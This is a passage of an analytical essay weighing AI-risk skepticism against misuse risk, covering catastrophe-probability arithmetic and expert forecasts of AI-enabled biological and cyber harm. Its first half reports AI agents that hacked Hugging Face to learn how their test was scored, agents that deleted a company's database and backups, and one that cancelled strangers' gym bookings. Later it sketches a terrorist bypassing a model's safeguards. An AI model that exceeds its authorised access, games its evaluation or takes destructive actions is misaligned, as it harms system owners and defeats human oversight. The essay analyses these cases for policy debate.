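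| A criminal gives one instruction to many agents | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| An agent breaks into a system to complete a harmless task | Yes | Yes, including means that nobody authorised | Not shown | No |

### Whether the Hugging Face agents had aims of their own

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, doesn't think accepting misuse risk means accepting dangerous agents. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. "It's not gone rogue." The agents' main motive, to learn how their test was scored, supports this because knowing the scoring is a means of passing the test.

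Two other findings fit the skeptic's view less well. The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Some also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group, which a tool that only pursues its assigned task should not do. A skeptic can reply that the agents were all trying to beat the same test, and that some of those that took such risks believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

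Cancelling the task might have helped show whether the agents had independent aims, but the incident didn't test this cleanly. Activity died down after many of the agents' runs had ended, so we can't tell what those agents would have done next. On balance, the evidence better fits agents that chose forbidden means than agents with independent aims.

The incident refutes the most sweeping denial, the claim by Higgins (2026) in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* that AI cannot think for itself or "take independent actions". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the break-in the first publicly known case in which an autonomous AI system designed and carried out such an attack. One could define "independent" so strictly that no machine would ever qualify, but that would not reduce the risk of such attacks.

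Higgins is more persuasive about responsibility, and worries that talk of rogue agents lets companies like OpenAI avoid blame. Schneier (2026), in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, dislikes the phrase for similar reasons. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, adds that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. These concerns are compatible with agents choosing their own means, since a company can be responsible for its agent's actions just as an owner is responsible when their dog bites a visitor. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

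LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes also mainly concerns who was at fault. It is probably fair to OpenAI, but it has little bearing on later agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Specific risks and an incomplete list

In their September 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to people who saw these incidents as steps towards a catastrophe. They think safety researchers treat rogue agents as inherently catastrophic because the researchers assume such agents would bring an endless list of risks. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify specific risks and build defences against each one. They put autonomous cyberoffence first and want similar investment in defences against biological risks and military AI.

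This approach has the advantage of working against both misuse and runaway agents. An escaped agent still needs some way of hurting people. If engineers have repaired a flaw in a hospital's server, neither a criminal's agent nor an escaped one can use it. A skeptic can therefore prepare for both without settling what, if anything, an agent wants.

The weakness of listing risks is that somebody has to think of each one first. Let L be a catastrophe that an agent causes by a listed route, and U one that it causes by an unlisted route. The probability of at least one of them is at most P(L) + P(U), and a defence designed for a listed route may leave P(U) unchanged.

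The AI Futures Project made a version of this objection in its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of speculative risks. It warned about "black swans", events that don't fit policymakers' models, and against treating great uncertainty as proof of safety. As an example, it cited early 2020, when some people dismissed the possibility of a global Covid pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions.

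Gaps in the list matter more when an adversary is looking for them. If defenders cover nine routes out of ten, a random failure will occur on the uncovered route about one time in ten, but a clever adversary will take it nearly every time. The AI Futures Project is talking about superintelligent AI, which it compares to the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad, which would go around whatever protection its target had chosen. But people with capable agents can look for gaps too, so Kapoor and Narayanan can't answer this objection just by doubting that AI will have aims of its own.

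Skeptics can answer that an incomplete list of dangers is still better than none, because it is hard to build defences against a danger that nobody can describe. They also expect to have time to extend the list. Their "continuity hypothesis" predicts that dangerous behaviour will show up while it is still fairly mild. They think recent events support this, because the rogue agents involved attracted wide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

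The record is mixed. Ball said the agents had operated "undetected for weeks", and Hugging Face went to the FBI before it knew who or what had attacked it. OpenAI explained the methods afterwards, but as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, malicious attackers won't. Accidents at AI companies may give defenders useful early warnings that a deliberate attacker has good reason to withhold.

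### Danger without rogue intent

Schneier's argument doesn't depend on an AI's motives. People never state all the conditions on a request. If someone asks a colleague for coffee, the colleague won't snatch a cup from a stranger, even though nobody ruled that out. An AI system doesn't understand the context in the same way, so it may carry out a request in a way the person would hate. Schneier compares it to a genie that grants a wish too literally.

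Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, give two examples besides Hugging Face. In April, an agent doing a routine job for a company ran into a problem and deleted the company's database and all its backups. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Neither agent had to rebel to do this. Schneier considers unintended hacking worse than deliberate hacking because people might never find out about it.

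The Hugging Face case only partly fits Schneier's explanation that an AI system can cheat because it has "no concept of the box" it is supposed to stay inside. These agents recognised that they were going beyond their assignment. That makes the problem harder, because clearer instructions might not have stopped them.

Criminals' instructions are incomplete too, and criminals have less reason to add safeguards. A blackmailer might tell agents to extort as many companies as possible, and the agents might shut down a hospital that the blackmailer would have avoided for fear of the police. The attack would begin as misuse, but part of the harm would come from misalignment, because the agents would have acted against their user's intent.

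An AI system could still be more dangerous if it had aims of its own. The gym agent had no reason to continue once it had booked the class, while a system with a lasting aim might keep working around every attempt to stop it. But people can also give agents lasting aims. A terrorist or an army could tell agents to keep attacking no matter what anyone did to stop them. If the agents were capable enough, the victims would face much the same danger as from a rogue AI.

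### Which kinds of skepticism survive

The claim that AI can't act without a person directing each step is false, and it is inconsistent with a serious worry about automated hacking. The claim that agents can't complete long tasks is also false, at least for software. LeCun can still argue that agents would do badly in the physical world, which would limit what a runaway system could do but matter less to a human attacker.

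Skepticism based on agents' unreliability is still defensible for now. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably protects people from an AI takeover, but doesn't expect the gap to last. A skeptic who relies on it is making a forecast about technology, and should be able to say how reliable an agent would have to become to prove that forecast wrong. The gap gives less protection against criminals, who can often try again when an agent fails.

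In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described a future in which control would be "primarily in the hands of people and organizations". This fits the misuse cases fairly well, since people set the goals in all of them. But human control is reassuring only when those people are both well-meaning and competent. Criminals are not well-meaning, and OpenAI fell short on competence in July.

The skeptics' doubt that AI will develop dangerous aims of its own is the one least weakened by accepting misuse risk. A criminal who succeeds with a swarm of agents is no evidence of such aims, and the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence at most. Kapoor and Narayanan can also still deny that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, because the harm it does depends on which systems it can reach and how well people have protected them.

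## Whether low catastrophe estimates survive once misuse is counted

Skeptics who doubt that AI will develop dangerous aims of its own can reasonably give a low probability of a catastrophe caused by autonomous AI. But these estimates leave out what criminals, terrorists or governments might deliberately do with AI, and people often quote them as if they covered all the risks from AI.

### How the two risks combine

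Let a be the probability of a catastrophe from autonomous AI over some period, and m the probability of one from misuse over the same period. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − a)(1 − m), so the chance of at least one is

total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − m).

As an invented example, suppose a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe from rogue AI (a) at 0.5% and from misuse (m) at 3%. The total is 1 − 0.995 × 0.97, or about 3.5%, which is seven times a. If new research led the skeptic to halve a, the total would fall only to about 3.2%, so the argument about rogue AI has little effect on this skeptic's estimate of the overall risk.

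If only human extinction counts as a catastrophe, m might fall to 0.05%, because misuse is much less likely to kill everyone than to kill a great many people. If a stays at 0.5%, the total is about 0.55%, close to the skeptic's original figure.

The two risks probably aren't independent, since a country with a badly protected power grid is exposed to both, but this hardly affects the total when the numbers are this small. Whatever the relationship between a and m, the total must lie between the larger of them (3% in the first example) and their sum (3.5%).

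### Why many estimates don't compare

The formula works only if a and m refer to the same outcome and period, and published estimates often don't. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% is for a catastrophic outcome, so comparing it with Marcus's "maybe 3%" for extinction won't show which of them is more worried.

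The definition of catastrophe can greatly change an estimate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a disaster could qualify without killing anyone. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of such an outcome by 2030. Earlier forecasting tournaments had produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by the same year, but one of them had set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

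Time periods are easier to convert, but people often forget to convert them. A risk of 0.3% a year would add up to about 20% if it stayed constant from 2027 to the end of 2100. That is much higher than a risk of 3% by 2100, even though 0.3% a year sounds much lower.

Estimates also differ in which harms they count and what response they assume. An estimate might cover all epidemics that people cause or only the additional ones that AI makes possible, and it might assume that governments respond to the danger or that they do nothing. A reader who commented on an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor used the example of an asteroid to show why the assumed response matters. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect any large asteroid, they could put the risk of extinction near zero, but people would still need to prepare to deflect one.

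### Four ways to answer with a number

A skeptic can respond to this arithmetic by accepting a higher total, counting only extinction, denying that AI adds much risk, relying on defence, or refusing to give a number. Several skeptics combine two or three of these responses.

The simplest response is to accept a higher total risk of catastrophe. Marcus does this when he says that catastrophe is likely but extinction is not. Ng goes part of the way. He called deliberate misuse the main doomsday risk worth studying, though he doubted that AI would help much with a whole biological attack. A skeptic who accepts a higher total gives up little. They can still say that fear of rogue machines is exaggerated and that governments should worry about laboratories and hospitals instead, but they can't say that AI is safe overall on the grounds that machines have no aims.

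Marcus's p(doom) figures cover only extinction, as did the debate motion that Mitchell opposed. Some evidence suggests that counting only extinction keeps m small. In a 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters considered the risks of catastrophe and extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and biology. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) thought biology the least likely of the three to cause either. But the tournament predates ChatGPT, and in any case a health minister has to prepare for an epidemic that would leave most people alive. Skeptics can legitimately count only extinction as long as they say so and don't then describe the result as the risk from AI.

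Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI adds much to the risk of biological weapons, and LeCun makes a broader version of this claim by comparing language models to a search engine. On this view, m in the formula includes only the risk that AI adds. Suppose the chance of a human-caused catastrophe is 2% without AI and 3% with it. AI then adds one percentage point, which brings the total to about 1.5%, three times the 0.5% for a alone. To bring the total back near 0.5%, the skeptic has to show that AI adds almost nothing. That was a defensible reading of the laboratory evidence from 2025, but it is hard to believe about hacking.

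For hacking, Kapoor and Narayanan rely mostly on defence, as LeCun relies on good AI to fight bad AI. If m is 3%, new defences would have to stop five out of six otherwise successful attacks just to reduce it to the level of a. They might do so, but a forecast should use the defences that people are likely to have, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves don't expect a smooth transition by default in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their case for resilience is mostly a recommendation about what to build, so it can't justify a low estimate for the next few years.

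### Refusing to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor also think governments should not base policy on these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a doubter, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk from similar past cases, called a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

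A forecaster can also use a reliable model. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, though nobody has observed one, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. This works because asteroid impacts are purely physical, whereas the future of AI depends on inventions and politics.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Geoffrey Hinton, who has estimated the risk at 10 to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

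A forecaster's good record on other questions, such as elections, doesn't show that they can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a negligible one. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, but never gives a figure below 1%, so G rates a one-in-a-million event as one in a hundred. G overstates such dangers by a factor of 10,000, but the two forecasters differ on only a small share of questions, and the usual scoring rules barely penalize G for it. With one common rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be confident that F would score better than G.

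Part of their objection is political, because they think a government that restricts what people may do has to justify it with more than somebody's hunch. They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, and they accept that the estimates could in theory become better grounded. But they don't avoid numbers entirely themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. LeCun likewise says that any figure is a wild guess, but then gives a vague estimate of his own, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

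### Whether the refusal covers misuse

The 2024 essay is mostly about superintelligence and loss of control. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to "AI risk" in general, but the risk they call speculative is catastrophic misalignment, by which they mean that it may turn out to be zero. They do not put misuse in that category, and they write that "the risk of bioweapons is real". Their example of a non-speculative risk is nuclear war, which, like misuse, depends on what people decide to do with weapons they know how to make.

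By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, a skeptic can't dismiss misuse as speculative. The objection that forecasters lack a reference class is also weaker for misuse, because terrorists have tried to use biological weapons before and past epidemics have known death tolls. Righetti's model of lone attackers draws on case studies of bioterrorism and on comparable events in other fields. Its results are still very uncertain. For attackers without AI's help, the 90% interval for the annual chance of such an attack runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. But other people can check and dispute each step of the model separately, which they can't do with an intuitive guess about superintelligence.

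The AI Futures Project rejects the category of speculative risk. It accepts that the risk from AI is harder to estimate than that of nuclear war, but calls this a difference of degree, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Both risks may depend on some unknown fact, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents, and someone with perfect foreknowledge would put each risk at either 0% or 100%.

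This shows that the boundary is blurry, but the distinction still holds. Nobody seriously doubts that nuclear war is possible, whereas informed people disagree about whether an AI system could ever take over. The group's warning against treating great uncertainty as proof of safety is the stronger objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that policy can rest on robustness instead of probabilities. A robust policy helps, or at least does no harm, if the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. Screening DNA orders is robust in this sense because it works against attackers with or without AI. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, also recommends ways of handling uncertainty that don't require a probability, but allows that expert guesses may be the best evidence available. A reader of the 2024 essay objected that Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible,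 but the same uncertainty means that policies should also be good enough if the risk is high.

Choosing robust policies still requires some numbers, because almost every policy costs something. Suppose, using invented costs, that a screening programme costs $100 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. It pays for itself if that chance is above 0.02%. An equally effective restriction that costs $50 billion a year pays for itself only if the chance is above 10%. A government can use this reasoning without knowing the true probability. It only has to judge whether the probability is likely to be above each threshold, and even a rough forecast can help with that.

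### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

The most detailed forecasts of this kind come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then said how their answers would change if AI gained each of 13 capabilities.

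The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4% with safeguards. By these estimates, safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI.

That result only partly supports the skeptics' faith in defence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the package combined mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers with protection against jailbreaks and a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models closed. Narayanan and Kapoor want the screening but oppose the closed-weights requirement. The 0.4% is a forecast for the whole package, so they can't claim it for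 screening alone.

The experts were badly wrong about timing. Most thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A later survey suggests that this did not raise the risk to 1.5% a year. In 2026, Parry, Williams and colleagues reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* on 77 forecasters whom they had first questioned after o3 passed the test. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. These were perhaps mostly different people, but it also seems likely that passing the test meant less in practice than the experts had expected.

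The forecasters in the later survey also predicted the results of the trial with 153 novices. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists, at 40%, were furthest off. Experts seem to have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. After learning the result, 26 people lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

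If the annual risk p stays the same every year, the risk over ten years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

| Median forecast | Condition | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, experts | None | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| | AI matches the best virologists on the test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |
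| Parry and colleagues, all forecasters | After the trial | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| | If a new trial finds a fivefold uplift | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Righetti's reviewers, lone attackers only | No help from AI | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | AI coaches attackers in laboratory work and planning | 0.6% | 5.8% |

None of these rows gives a value for m. Parry and colleagues' definition of a human-caused outbreak includes accidental laboratory leaks, which aren't misuse. Righetti's reviewers considered only individuals and very small groups. The forecasts also aren't independent, since Righetti helped write the 2025 survey. But the difference between rows gives a rough idea of what AI might add. In the 2025 survey, that difference is about 11 percentage points over ten years in the worst case shown and about one point with safeguards.

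Narayanan and Kapoor would object that these are still guesses, and the spread of the forecasts supports that objection. Before the trial's results were known, the middle half of estimates from Parry and colleagues' forecasters ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that few people in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, and they doubted that evidence would shift anyone's view of extinction. But in Parry and colleagues' study, the results of a single experiment changed many forecasts, and the range became much narrower. Some of that change may be groupthink, since the forecasters also saw one another's answers, but evidence does seem able to change forecasts about misuse.

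The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the closest available to an estimate for both kinds of danger together. Its experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies do nothing new, and misalignment about 17%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figures were 12% and 9%. If the first two risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be about 34%, but Saeri and colleagues warn that such outcomes are probably correlated, and they did not ask for a joint probability.

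Skeptics have good reason to distrust the size of these numbers. The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, which looks like forecaster G's habit of never going below a certain floor. The order of the risks is more interesting, because a panel far more worried than the skeptics agrees with them that misuse is the more likely danger.

### Noah Smith's change of mind

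The economics blogger Noah Smith is a skeptic whose estimate rose without any new fear of rogue machines. In 2023, Smith argued that language models were not going to destroy the human race because all they could do was talk. They would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach someone how to do it. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), Smith says this was probably right about the chatbots of the time but overlooked that computer code is also a language, and one that AI can learn easily because a computer can check whether a program works. A model that writes and runs code can also act on the world.

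Smith still considers a robot uprising a distant worry. Machines would have to control mines, chip factories and robot production before they could do without people, and he expects very advanced AI to prefer peaceful coexistence. He worries somewhat more that an AI could sabotage farm machinery, nearly all of which runs on software, and that people could starve within weeks. But many companies make AI, so someone could probably use another system to repair the damage. He worries most about bioterrorism. In his scenario, a terrorist bypasses a model's safeguards, has it design a hundred deadly viruses in simulation, and then has it hack into automated laboratories that make and release them.

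If that were possible, software could do work that now requires trained people, removing the barrier that reassures skeptics most. Biological and cyber risks also could not be estimated separately. But for the terrorist to succeed, the viruses would have to work without testing, and laboratories would have to be far more automated and far less well guarded than they are now. Smith says he doesn't know whether the scenario is possible.

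Smith also admits that an earlier gloomy post was partly due to his pet rabbit being sick. Narayanan and Kapoor have roughly this kind of influence in mind when they call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Smith's reason for worrying more about misuse is better, because he points to a specific ability that AI lacked in 2023 and has now. He gives no probability, but in terms of the formula, his m has gone up and his a for the near future has stayed low.

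### What the estimates leave out

Military AI is the largest gap in the skeptics' account. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in 2025 that it was an area of concern, but left it out of their essay. A government that used AI to attack another country's power grid would be misusing it in the ordinary sense, and governments have more money, skill and patience than any terrorist. The epidemic forecasts from Righetti's reviewers also leave out states. Saeri and colleagues' category of weapons and cyberattacks includes autonomous weapons, which may partly explain its high figure. A skeptic's estimate of m that covers only criminals and terrorists is therefore probably too low, though nobody has shown by how much.

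The formula also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include growing inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. They write that if AI is a normal technology, such systemic risks are "far more important" than the catastrophic ones. These harms come from people and organisations who use AI to advance their own interests, often legally. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any of this would threaten human survival, but they do not claim that AI will do little damage.

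Systemic harms can't simply be added to the total, because there is no single event to assign a probability to, but they can still affect m. Resilience depends on working public institutions and on people believing official warnings, so a country where AI has eroded these will find it harder to contain an epidemic or recover from a cyberattack.
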